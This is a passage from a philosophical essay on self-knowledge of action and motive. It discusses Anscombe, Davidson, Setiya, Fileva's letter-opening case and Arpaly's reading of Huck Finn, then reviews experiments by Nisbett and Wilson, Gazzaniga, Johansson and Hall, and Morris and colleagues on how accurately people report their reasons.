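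The list also helps to separate mistakes caused by false beliefs from other mistakes. One shopper reaches for the butter and absent-mindedly picks up the tub next to it. Another picks up a tub that says "butter" but has margarine inside. Neither basket matches its list, but the second shopper did just what he would have done if his belief had been true, so he first needs to correct his belief about the tub. Hamlet and the officer are like him. Davidson's example is closer to the absent-minded shopper. A man means to tell his companion "your hat is on backwards" but says "your bat is on hackwards". He need not have any false belief about hats or words.

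The agent doesn't know the false description to be true in any of these cases. A man who is putting margarine in his basket doesn't know that he is buying butter, even if butter is on his list. Anscombe raised this objection herself, asking how knowledge could be independent of what happens and still be knowledge of what happens. She answered with a remark of Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil, that the mistake is in the performance and not in the judgement. Many readers have taken her to mean that the agent's knowledge is independent of the outcome. Özaltun argues that they misread her and that she meant knowledge of what happens throughout. This seems the better view for her to hold. We can use the distinction between performance and judgement to decide what to correct when an action and an intention don't match, but it doesn't make a false description something the agent knew.

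It is also hard to say what entitles Ellie to her belief if she hasn't observed anything. Yannig Luthra argues that she must be entitled to beliefs about what she is doing, because she ought to act on good practical reasoning, and a norm can apply to someone only if she could be warranted in believing that she was complying with it. For example, I can't be obliged to keep my heart at 80 beats a minute if I can never tell whether I am doing so. Lam objects that even if this argument proved that Ellie is entitled to such beliefs, it wouldn't explain what produces the entitlement. Similarly, if Joel would have contacted his friend had he been alive, and he hasn't, this may prove that he is dead, but it doesn't explain how he died. Lam also thinks that Luthra's argument fails as a proof.

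### The carbon copier

Anscombe can set aside the false descriptions in these examples, because the agents aren't doing what they say, intentionally or otherwise. Davidson's carbon copier is a harder case for her. A man writes on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon sheets, pressing hard to make ten legible copies. He can't see the lower sheets and isn't at all confident that the writing is getting through. Davidson says that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally, although he knows only that he is trying to. Davidson also describes a man who writes a will to provide for his children and is unsure until his death whether he has succeeded.

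The copier is doing what he means to do but lacks the belief that he is, which is different from having a false belief. This need not affect his reason. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, distinguishes two beliefs an agent may have. One is a general belief she has before she acts, for example that turning on the light will illuminate the room, and it is part of her reason. The other is about the particular action, for example that this movement of hers is illuminating the room, and it is her awareness of what she is doing.

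This distinction helps to explain why a single error often undermines both the agent's reason and her description of her action. The officer believes that pressing the button will bring the steward, so he believes that this particular press is a way of ordering tea. The copier, by contrast, can act on the belief that pressing hard will probably produce ten copies, which is reason enough to press hard, without believing that this attempt is working.

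Defenders of Anscombe have several replies. Hunter argues that she never claimed that an agent knows her action under every description under which it is intentional, and that the example refutes only that claim. The copier knows that he is writing and that he is pressing hard. Anscombe accepted that people often fail to get what they are ultimately after, such as pleasure or health. She thought that only mistakes about what one is doing under its "more immediate descriptions" must be rare. Davidson wrote that action requires that what the agent does "is known to him under some description", so Hunter thinks that the two largely agreed.

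This may make them sound closer than they were. Anscombe also wrote that the agent's knowledge gives the descriptions under which he is carrying out an intention. On a natural reading, those descriptions cover only what he knows he is doing, so "making ten copies" can't be among them unless the copier knows that he is making ten.

Michael Thompson, whom Özaltun quotes, limits the knowledge in question to action that is still under way. This suggests a different reply. Someone can be baking a cake even if the oven later breaks down and the cake is never finished. Similarly, a copier who will check the bottom sheet and go over any faint writing again perhaps already knows that he is making ten copies, whether or not the writing has reached the bottom sheet yet. This seems right about a copier who can check and try again, but one who has a single attempt and must hand over the stack unseen may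 still be making ten copies without knowing it.

A defender of the unrestricted claim that people know what they are intentionally doing might say that the man making ten copies is intentionally trying to make them but not intentionally making them. Davidson considers a similar move, on which the man writing his will strictly intends only to try to provide for his children. He replies that this sounds wrong, because we would more naturally say that the man is trying, and intends to succeed. It does sound wrong for the man writing his will, but whether it sounds wrong for the man making copies depends on his chances of success. If they are no better than those of someone buying a lottery ticket, it is odd to say that he made the copies intentionally, just as nobody wins a lottery intentionally. If they are fairly good and he is merely anxious, Davidson's description of him as making the copies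 intentionally seems correct, and then the unrestricted claim is false.

Kieran Setiya has proposed a weaker claim. As Holmen (2011) describes his view in *Ethics and the Nature of Action*, intending to do something involves a belief about what one is doing and why, and this belief is often but not always knowledge. This helps with Hamlet and the officer, who had false beliefs about what they were doing. It doesn't obviously help with the copier, who lacks even a confident belief, unless partial confidence is enough.

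### Does an agent have to be right about something?

This leaves the weaker claim, which Hunter finds in both philosophers, that anyone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing under at least one description. Davidson thought such a description is always available. I may be unable to say how my fingers move when I tie my shoelaces, but I know I am moving them in just the way required to tie my shoelaces. He admitted that descriptions like this are trivial.

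These descriptions are also easier to get wrong than they look. If I have picked up one lace from each shoe, I am not moving my fingers in the way required to tie either shoe. I am still right only under a less specific description, such as "I'm moving my fingers" or "I'm doing something with these laces". The man who says "your bat is on hackwards" is likewise wrong about which words he is uttering, but right that he is talking to his companion.

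James's patient is wrong even about moving his body, but he is not an exception to the claim. If trying isn't an action, he hasn't acted. If it is, he is right that he is trying. This defence leaves the claim rather weak, though, because almost anyone who means to do something can correctly say "I'm trying".

Habitual actions are a harder test. A driver deep in conversation changes gear, and a minute later can't say whether she did. Harry Frankfurt's account of action, which Di Nucci defends, seems to fit her case. On this account, a movement is an action if it is under the person's guidance, and guidance may require only being ready to intervene. Frankfurt's own example is a driver who lets his car coast downhill because he is happy with its speed and direction. Neither driver need be thinking about what they are doing. But the first driver could probably have told us she was changing gear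 if we had asked her at the time, and it is hard to see how anyone could be ready to correct a car's course without some accurate idea of where it was going. So the weaker claim is plausible, provided that knowing what one is doing doesn't require attending to it.

If it is true, there is a limit to how wrong people can be about their own intentional actions, because someone who was right about nothing she was doing wouldn't be doing anything intentionally. It also means that, in an error case, we can always attach the agent's reason to some description that doesn't repeat her mistake. For example, we can say that Hamlet stabbed the man behind the arras because he took him for the king, and that the officer pressed the button because he thought it would bring him tea.

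An agent can be right about one description of her action and still be wrong about her reason for it. Jane opens Emma's letter out of curiosity but thinks she is doing it to protect her sister, even though she knows that she is opening a letter.

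## Can someone be wrong about why she acts?

In Iskra Fileva's *A Puzzle About Knowledge in Action*, Jane hesitates to open her younger sister Emma's letter, then decides that she must know what it says because she thinks somebody has a dangerous influence on Emma. But Jane is curious by nature, and it is mainly curiosity that moves her. She is wrong about whether her worry made her open the letter. Unlike Othello's suspicion, though, the worry itself could be correct, since Emma may really have a dangerous friend.

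The case is puzzling because each of these claims is plausible, but they can't all be true:

- Jane opens the letter for a reason.
- Anyone who acts for a reason knows what her reason is.
- Jane doesn't know why she opens the letter.

One option is to allow that people can act for reasons they don't know about. Otherwise, we have to say either that Jane opens the letter for no reason or that she knows her reason. If we say she has none, we have to treat a considered decision like a nervous tic and then explain why we hold her responsible for it. Saying that she knows her reason means rejecting or reinterpreting much of what we say when we attribute hidden motives to each other.

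Fileva takes this last option, but she also gives an example that seems to count against it. Suppose I ask why you are tapping on the floor, and you say you hadn't realised that you were. I can't object that I asked for your reason, not whether you had noticed, because you have in effect told me that you had no reason. That would be hard to explain if people can act for reasons without knowing it.

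The tapping example may not show that people who act for a reason must know what that reason is. You didn't know that you were tapping, whereas Jane knows that she is opening a letter. So the example suggests only that people who do something for a reason know that they are doing it.

### The case for first-person authority

In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), Kieran Setiya holds that acting for a reason includes having a belief about what one's reason is. He gives the example of someone walking to the shops to buy a hammer, who doesn't normally have to ask himself why he is going. Setiya reaches his view by asking what is missing from a story about Freud. Freud's sister told him that only his old inkstand spoiled the look of his desk, and he later swept it to the floor with an unusually clumsy movement. Freud's own interpretation was that he wanted his sister to buy him a new one. His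 desire and a belief about how to satisfy it produced the movement, but Setiya thinks it is clear that Freud didn't break the inkstand for a reason.

Perhaps Freud lacked an intention. But Setiya also imagines a law student whose parents have pressed him into the subject and who sincerely believes that it suits him. The student ignores his lethargy and poor grades. His beliefs about these signs then produce a decision to leave, but he doesn't realise this and finds the decision capricious. He leaves intentionally, but in Setiya's view he doesn't leave for those reasons. A person can also act for a reason without approving of it. A philosopher may ask a visiting speaker derisive questions because he enjoys humiliating people, even though he thinks this is a bad reason to ask them. Setiya concludes that the philosopher has a belief about why he is doing what he does, and that Freud and the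 student lack such a belief about themselves.

Jane's belief about her reason is false, so she meets the requirement if any belief will do, but not if acting for a reason requires knowing what that reason is. Setiya concedes that self-deceived action seems possible, but he regards it as at best a marginal case of acting for a reason. Fileva replies that it isn't rare. An employer may hire a minority candidate believing that she is the best qualified, but partly to prove to himself that he isn't racist. Someone may think he is starting a business for the thrill of the risk when he is really trying to show his father that he can do it. These examples are believable, though only experiments could show how common such mistakes are.

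Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) suggests that our authority about our own minds comes from deciding what to believe and do. If you ask me whether I believe that it will rain, I think about the weather, not about myself. If you ask why I am going to London, I consider the reasons for going. I don't work out my reasons by watching what I do, because it is up to me to decide what to do and on what grounds. Moran doesn't conclude that we are infallible. A patient may accept her analyst's evidence that she believes someone has betrayed her, yet conclude, when she considers what the person did, that it was no betrayal. She then knows about her belief only from evidence, as the analyst does.

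Jane resembles this patient, except that no analyst has spoken to her. She has deliberated and concluded that Emma's safety justifies opening the letter. If that conclusion governs what she does, she is right about why she does it. But thinking harder about Emma's safety won't show her whether the conclusion governs what she does.

Alvarez describes a motivating reason as one that counts in favour of acting "in the agent's eyes". Eslami (2024), in *Knowing One's Own Motivating Reasons*, thinks definitions like this seem to rule out mistakes about one's own reasons, although he grants that the philosophers who give them don't explicitly defend such a strong claim. If something is Jane's reason because of how it looks to her, it may seem that she can't be wrong about whether it is her reason.

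However, a motivating reason must also move the agent. Singh, in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, makes this a separate condition. In his example, Jordy is deciding whether to volunteer for a charity. Jordy knows that volunteering would help people and that this counts in favour of doing it, but it doesn't move him. He volunteers because it will impress someone he is attracted to. In Singh's version, Jordy seems to know this. If he instead believed he was volunteering to help people, he would still be right that he regards helping people as a reason to volunteer, but wrong that it was his reason. So even if people have complete authority about what they see in favour of an action, it doesn't follow that they have the same authority about which of these considerations they act on.

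### The quarrel and the raft

David Velleman's "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992) describes a man who discovers why he acted as he did only afterwards. He meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had hardened in the weeks before the meeting into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution made his replies hurtful. During the quarrel he would presumably have said that he was raising his voice because of what his friend had just said.

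The man had a settled purpose, not a stray wish, and he found out about it much as an observer might. But Velleman didn't present this as a case of acting for an unknown reason. He thought the man could believe that his resentment was speaking and not he himself. The man's desires caused a decision, which caused the behaviour, as a theory like Davidson's requires, yet he seems to have taken no part in it. Velleman described the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind" (quoted in Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation*). Hornsby thinks this is the wrong place to look for an agent. On Velleman's reading, the case doesn't threaten first-person authority, because the man didn't fully act on his resolution and so had no reason of his own to be wrong about.

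The friend might not accept this. People do say that their resentment was speaking, but usually as part of an apology, and it doesn't excuse them the way a high fever might. If the man also picked the remarks that would hurt most, his resolution was guiding what he said, not merely making him louder. Even if Velleman is right about the quarrel, Jane's case is different, since she stopped to think about whether to open the letter.

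Nomy Arpaly's reading of *Huckleberry Finn*, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), poses more of a challenge to the claim that people know their own reasons. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes, as he was brought up to, that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When he meets two men hunting for runaways, he finds that he can't do it and tells them that the man on his raft is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak and decides not to bother with morality in future.

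Arpaly thinks Huck is wrong about himself. During their time together he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never concludes that Jim ought to be free. On her reading, Jim's humanity moves Huck to protect him. This is a good reason, and Huck deserves credit for acting on it, but he mistakes his action for a failure of will. Jonathan Bennett had earlier read the episode as a conflict between Huck's principles and his sympathy, with all the reasons on the side of the principles. If Bennett is right, Huck's sympathy overcame his principles, and he had no unacknowledged reason for protecting Jim.

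The novel gives Arpaly some support. As Huck paddles away, Jim calls after him that he is the best friend Jim has ever had, and the only one he has now, and Huck loses his determination to betray him. So Huck had in mind something that does count against betraying Jim, and it weakened his resolve to do it. The scene also suggests a more exact description of Huck's mistake. He may know quite well that Jim's words affected him, but he doesn't see that they gave him a reason.

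Singh holds that people act only for what they represent as a reason, and he thinks his view is compatible with cases like Huck's. On his account, an agent can represent something as a reason without believing that it is one, and can still judge that he ought to act otherwise. This seems a fair reply, but it makes it much easier for something to count as a reason "in the agent's eyes". If Jim's friendship can count in Huck's eyes while Huck sincerely puts his behaviour down to weakness, then the prospect of reading Emma's secrets can count in Jane's eyes without her admitting it.

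It is also hard to accept both Arpaly's view of Huck and Setiya's view of the law student. The student leaves because of facts that make it sensible to leave, but he can't make sense of his decision. If Huck acted for a good reason without recognising it, the student seems to have done so too.

### When a desire explains an act but gives no reason for it

Williams remarked in *Internal and external reasons* that an act may be related to an unconscious desire only symbolically. He was discussing the reasons people have, not the reasons they act on. He held that a desire someone is unaware of gives him a reason to do something only if doing it could answer a question that he might deliberate about and that arises partly from that desire.

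Ladner, in *Unconscious motives and intentional action*, imagines that John Wilkes Booth, who shot Abraham Lincoln, unconsciously associated the president with his father and wanted to kill Lincoln as if he were his father. Booth's resentment of his father would help to explain the shooting. But if Booth had asked himself how to get even with his father, shooting Lincoln would not have been a sensible answer, so on Williams's view the resentment gave him no reason to do it. It is also hard to say what consideration about his father Booth could have been acting on.

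Ladner also imagines a Booth who unconsciously wants to outdo his father and brother, both celebrated actors. Shooting the president in a theatre and then leaping onto the stage would be a horrible but effective way to become more famous than they were. Ladner thinks this desire, unlike the resentment, is connected with what Booth does intentionally, because Booth would count it among his reasons if he were honest with himself.

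Jane's curiosity is more like the desire for fame, because opening a letter is an obvious way to find out what is in it. So Williams's remark about symbolic links is no objection to saying that Jane had a reason she didn't know she had.

But Freud's desire for a new inkstand also passes Williams's test, because breaking the old one is a sensible way to get somebody to replace it. This leaves unexplained why Jane acts for a reason and Freud doesn't. Fileva thinks it is because Jane has an explanation of what she is doing. On her account, someone who acts for a reason must be able to give an explanation that cites reasons and makes the act intelligible, though it need not be true. Jane's explanation passes, but it wouldn't if she had opened the letter to look for a weather forecast. The agent must also care enough about having an explanation that lacking one would put her off acting, and she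 must know what she is doing under some fairly basic description. Velleman has argued that rational agents want to understand themselves. Fileva makes the weaker claim that they want to be able to make sense of what they do, and a false story can be enough for that.

Fileva accepts that, on this account, Freud would have broken the inkstand for a reason if he had told himself that he was checking whether it would survive a fall, while really wanting a new one. It seems strange that he could come to act for a reason by deceiving himself. Perhaps the difference is that Freud means to knock the inkstand off the desk in this version but not in the original. Jane certainly means to open the letter. Anyone who agrees with Setiya about the law student can't accept this simpler explanation, because the student means to leave, but Huck's case has already given us a reason to doubt Setiya's verdict.

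Even if Fileva is right that Jane acted for a reason, her account also doesn't settle what that reason was. Fileva refers in passing to Jane's "real reason", of which Jane is unaware, but denies that unconscious states of mind are themselves reasons.

### Three verdicts on Jane

Jane may have acted for a reason unknown to her. If so, her reason was more plausibly that the letter would tell her what Emma was up to than her curiosity itself, since even people who know they are curious don't usually think about their curiosity when they pry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a similar example from Michael Smith, in which a vain man goes to a particular shop because it has a mirror, but it never consciously occurs to him that this is his reason.

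Jane's reaction to the letter could support this verdict. Fileva supposes that it is signed "K. Edwards", and that Jane takes this to be Keira Edwards, the friend she worries about. It turns out to be from Katherine Edwards, a business partner. If Jane had only wanted to protect her sister, she should have been glad, but she is slightly disappointed. This is some evidence of curiosity, but it isn't conclusive, because a worried sister might also be disappointed that she still knows nothing about Keira. It would be stronger evidence if Jane went on to open other letters that couldn't bear on Emma's safety, or if she learned something alarming about Keira and did nothing about it.

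Eslami tries to settle questions like this by looking at the agent's character. He thinks that a motivating reason must be suitably connected with her character, but that she need not be able to report it. Since Jane is curious by nature, this would favour the first verdict. But character is weak evidence about any single act, because a curious person may also act to protect her sister. Eslami's approach also has trouble with people who act out of character. He discusses a man who flees a burning building and leaves his family inside, and suggests that if the man has always been devoted to them, he may not have fled intentionally. But a devoted father can panic and still know exactly what he is doing when he flees.

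A second verdict is that Jane acted for the reason she gives, and that her curiosity was another cause but not a reason. Curiosity might have made her quick to suspect that Emma was in danger, and the supposed danger then moved her to open the letter. Her curiosity would then be like the generosity that explains why Alvarez's Fred gives to charity. This verdict suits defenders of first-person authority, because they can say that Jane knows her motivating reason and is ignorant only of part of the explanation. The verdict would be more plausible if Jane left Emma's other letters alone, stopped reading when she saw that this one was about business, and felt relieved.

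But it wouldn't be enough to show that Jane would have left the letter sealed if she hadn't been worried about Emma. She might have wanted to read it all along and needed an excuse she could accept. Her worry would then have made a difference by quieting her conscience, but it still might not have been the reason she acted on.

Another of Eslami's examples helps separate hidden reasons from mere causes. I criticise a friend for a racist remark and believe I am doing so because it was offensive. Other people can see that I am really reacting to the person who made it. If they tell me so, they are correcting me about my motivating reason, not excusing me. If they said instead that I was irritable from pain after an operation, they would be mentioning a cause, and it might well excuse me. By this standard, Jane's curiosity looks more like a reason, because "you were just being nosy" is a criticism.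 But the standard isn't entirely reliable, since a drunk driver who swerves because of the alcohol has no excuse, yet he doesn't swerve for a reason.

The third verdict is that Jane acted for both reasons. Fileva says only that curiosity was Jane's main motive, which leaves room for this. People often act on more than one consideration. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone hoovers early in the morning both because she won't have time later and because it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The agent may be unaware of one of her reasons. Ladner imagines a Brutus who plots against Caesar to save the Republic, but also unconsciously envies Caesar's popularity and expects to win some of it for himself. We would have grounds for this verdict on Jane if the two considerations explained different things she did. Suppose she picks out the one letter that might be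 from Keira, sees that it is harmless, and then reads it to the end.

How deep Jane's mistake is depends on which verdict is correct. If curiosity only made her quicker to see danger, she could accept this and still say that she opened the letter to protect her sister Emma. If she acted for both reasons, she could no longer say that she was only protecting Emma. If she acted only to find out what Emma was up to, she would have to withdraw her explanation altogether, even if she was right about the danger.

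## What do experiments show about how people report their reasons?

Psychologists who study how often people are wrong about their reasons need a way to find out what influenced someone without relying on that person's own account. They can't stipulate the answer, as a philosopher can when saying that curiosity moved an invented character like Jane. Usually they vary one feature of a situation, check whether behaviour changes with it, and then ask people what affected them.

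### Stockings and detergents

Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier experiments and added several small ones in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the most influential work of this kind. In the best-known experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked why they had chosen a pair. When asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

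Since the stockings didn't differ in quality, position is the obvious explanation for the pattern of choices. But this is a conclusion about the group. Some of the people who chose the right-most pair might have chosen it wherever it lay, and those who chose the left-most pair weren't following the general tendency. So position influenced some shoppers, and nearly all the shoppers denied that it had influenced them, but we can't tell which denials were false.

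In another study, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, some chosen to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled how often students gave the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. On these figures, about half of those who gave an intended answer would have given it anyway, so some of the reasons they gave may have been correct.

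People also report influences that don't exist. Nisbett and Wilson asked 75 students to predict how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment, and told some of them that the shocks would do "no permanent damage". This reassurance had no effect on the predictions, but most of the students thought it had. In a similar study, students watched a film while somebody ran a power saw in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but 55% said that it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

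The review also covers Latané and Darley's finding that the more people overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in another room, the less likely any one of them is to help. Latané and Darley asked their participants about this in every way they could think of, but the participants kept denying that the presence of others had affected them.

### Would an observer have said the same?

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer questions about their reasons by judging what would plausibly cause behaviour like theirs, not by examining what went on in their minds. If so, someone who only hears about the situation should give the same answers.

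Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, said how such details would affect their own judgements.

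The readers were very accurate about what influenced their ratings of intelligence. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, but the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, the readers' reports correlated −0.31 with the actual effects, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same common-sense theories, which happen to be accurate about intelligence. They therefore proposed a strict test, under which people count as aware of an influence only if they report it more accurately than an observer could.

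Critics soon argued that some of the statistical tests in this research were inappropriate, and that a reanalysis of the applicant study showed the readers did have some access to their own thinking. A simpler problem is that the correlations compare average reports with average effects, so they can't show whether the readers whom the coffee influenced most were also the ones who said it had influenced them.

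Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had deliberately looked for influences people would get wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting what would matter. They also conceded that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that even where an influence was real, participants may have been right that something else was more important. They accepted that people might report their reasons more accurately if somebody alerted them beforehand and interrupted them while they were deciding.

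*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a related objection, that introspection is supposed to tell us about the process of deciding, not about what caused that process, and that it differs from remembering or reasoning about a decision afterwards. This seems right as a criticism of anyone who takes the stocking study to show that introspection in general is untrustworthy. It gives us less reason to trust everyday explanations, because we usually ask people for their reasons after they have acted, as Nisbett and Wilson did.

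### The chicken and the shovel

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux had more direct control over what their participant knew. In *The Integrated Mind* (1978) they described P.S., a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. They showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to the right half, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half controls, pointed to a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

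This is a standard example of confabulation, in which someone makes up an explanation without realising it. Gazzaniga and LeDoux could be confident about the real cause because they had chosen what to show each half of the brain.

P.S. seems to have made a different kind of mistake from the shoppers. Being on the right is no reason to choose a pair of stockings, but the snow scene does make the shovel a sensible choice. So the snow could have been his motivating reason, and if it was, he misreported it. It is unclear, though, whether we should say that P.S. took the snow to favour the shovel or only that half of his brain responded to it. The case shows that a person can fluently explain what he did with no information about what caused it, but not how often people with intact brains do this.

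### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues complained that psychologists constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson but that nobody was continuing their research. Johansson and Hall's group had already begun to do so with experiments on what they call "choice blindness". In a study published in 2005, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman was more attractive. An experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice, but in three of the 15 trials he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

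According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants explained their choice by citing features that only the second face had.

Johansson and Hall could rule out some of the reasons people gave for their choice. If only the woman in the second photograph is wearing earrings, then "I liked her earrings" can't be why somebody chose the first. So this experiment, unlike the stocking study, can show that a person has misreported her motivating reason, although it can't show what her reason was. Her mistake also depends on an earlier one about which face she chose. Other participants mentioned features that the face in their hand lacked, perhaps because they still remembered something of why they had made the original choice.

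Most people care little which of two strangers they find prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate from 1 to 9 how far they agreed with 12 statements. Some participants rated general principles, and others rated topical claims, such as that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The experimenters then asked them to read out three of their answers and explain them. By then, a slip of paper had come off the page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, which reversed the meaning of two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that the surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

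The participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, usually by saying they must have misread the question. They accepted the rest, and many argued for the new position. Three raters, who didn't know the participants' original answers, judged which side each explanation supported. They agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their original opinion at least once.

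Hall and colleagues emphasise that 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, but counting people who miss at least one change makes them seem more easily fooled than counting individual answers does. In a later experiment, reported in *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of the altered answers, yet 72% of participants missed at least one of three.

The mistake people made in the moral survey is also harder to identify. An argument for surveillance can't be what led someone to say that it should be forbidden. But a person asked to explain a moral opinion may try to say what supports it, instead of recalling what led her to tick a box. If so, she is wrong about what her opinion was, but she isn't misreporting her motivating reason, because she isn't reporting one.

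*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that other researchers have found choice blindness in many settings. But a guided interview can reduce it. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs. For some choices, an expert interviewer helped participants describe how they had chosen, and they then detected 80% of the swaps. This suggests that people can recover more about their choices than they ordinarily report. It doesn't prove that they recovered their reasons, because describing a choice in detail may just make the face easier to remember.

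### Choosing somewhere to live

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people know their own reasons. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent, which differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers also estimated each person's weights by finding the ones that best predicted that person's choices.

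The two sets of weights matched closely. In two studies of homes, the average correlation for an individual was 0.80 and 0.86, and in a study of films it was 0.57. The figures for homes are high partly because around half of the participants considered only one feature and just had to name it. Excluding these participants lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less good at describing their method, for example whether they had weighed up everything or used a shortcut. Between 35% and 47% described it entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

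Morris and colleagues also think that experiments in the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged how much people know, because they assumed that everyone weighs all the features of each option and adds up the results. In the new studies, only 40% of participants did that.

They then ran, in effect, Nisbett and Wilson's own test of awareness. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and was paid more for describing more accurately how that person had made them. The participants still did better, though they weren't paid for accuracy. Their correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This comparison was more demanding than the one in the applicant study, where observers had only a summary of each detail. So the participants must have known something about themselves that others couldn't work out from their behaviour or from common sense.

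The results seem to have surprised decision scientists. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 of them and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean guess was 0.44, and no one guessed higher than 0.80.

These findings are compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues gave participants a list of features that anyone might consider when choosing a home and asked about those. They also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson, by contrast, asked about an influence that nobody would think of as a reason. People may be good at reporting which considerations they acted on and bad at reporting everything else that affected them.

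### Is being on the right a reason?

In *Why Did You Really Do It?*, Gascón (2021) makes a similar point using Alvarez's three kinds of reason. On this view, the stocking study revealed only an explanatory reason, the position of the stockings, which influenced the shoppers much as a medicine might make somebody aggressive. It didn't reveal a normative reason, because nothing favoured any of the pairs, or a motivating reason, because nobody chose a pair in the light of its position. If Gascón is right, the shoppers didn't know part of the explanation for what they did, but they weren't necessarily wrong about their motivating reasons.

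Gascón reaches this conclusion partly by requiring that an agent consciously consider a motivating reason, which would also rule out hidden reasons like Jane's by definition. But we don't need such a strong requirement for the stockings case. Even someone who believes in unconscious reasons can say that the stockings' position wasn't one, because it is hard to see how anybody could take it to count in favour of a pair.

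The bystanders are a more difficult case. A person who knows that several others have heard the seizure might well treat that as a reason to stay where she is, since one of them will probably help. Gascón himself allows that this expectation might be legitimate. If a bystander stayed put because of this thought but told the experimenters that the others made no difference, she was either wrong about her motivating reason or not being honest about it. Nisbett and Wilson noted that people have a strong motive to deny that something so trivial kept them from helping. In this respect the bystanders resemble Jane more than the shoppers do.

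Gascón denies that position was a rival motivating reason, but he accepts that we infer the causes of our own actions and so can always be wrong about what motivated us. He suggests that when people justify what they did, we should worry less about whether they are giving their real motives and more about whether what they say is true and consistent. The shoppers' justifications fail because no pair was better made than another. If somebody says he helped for unselfish reasons, we can check whether he also helps when he has nothing to gain.

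That may be good advice about justifications, but the original question is still interesting. We often want to know whether a friend helped us out of kindness, even when we agree that helping was right.

### More than one motive

Gascón thinks that the reasons the shoppers gave played no part in their choices. Hubacher Haerle argues in *On Self-Knowledge of Motives* (*The Monist*) that this doesn't follow from the experiment. It would follow only if each action had a single true motive, so that finding one cause ruled out all the others, an assumption he calls a myth.

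Suppose a shopper says she chose the right-most pair because it looked the nicest. Its position and appearance may both have contributed to her choice, or its position may have made it look nicer to her, which led her to choose it. Either way, what she says is true but incomplete. Hubacher Haerle points out that every explanation leaves something out. He discusses Wilson's imagined customer, who orders a chicken sandwich because it is healthier than a burger. She doesn't realise that seeing a very overweight person that morning made her think about her health. It would still be odd to say that she doesn't know why she ordered the sandwich.

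The argument also works for a shopper who says that her pair had a finer knit. It didn't, so hers is an error case like that of the woman with the dishonest cousin, but she could still have chosen the pair because she thought its knit was finer.

Hubacher Haerle claims only that the stocking study is compatible with this interpretation, but the study is equally compatible with the shopper thinking of the fine knit as a reason only when asked. His argument also hardly applies to the students who thought the reassurance about electric shocks had affected them. As far as the researchers could tell, the reassurance had no effect, so these students don't seem to have mentioned one real influence and overlooked another.

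He also accepts that being right by luck isn't enough to know one's motive. Nisbett and Wilson could reply that people who rely on common-sense theories are right only by luck, when the theory happens to fit. The point that actions have several causes doesn't answer this objection. The comparison with observers in Morris and colleagues' studies answers it better, at least for the sort of choices they examined.

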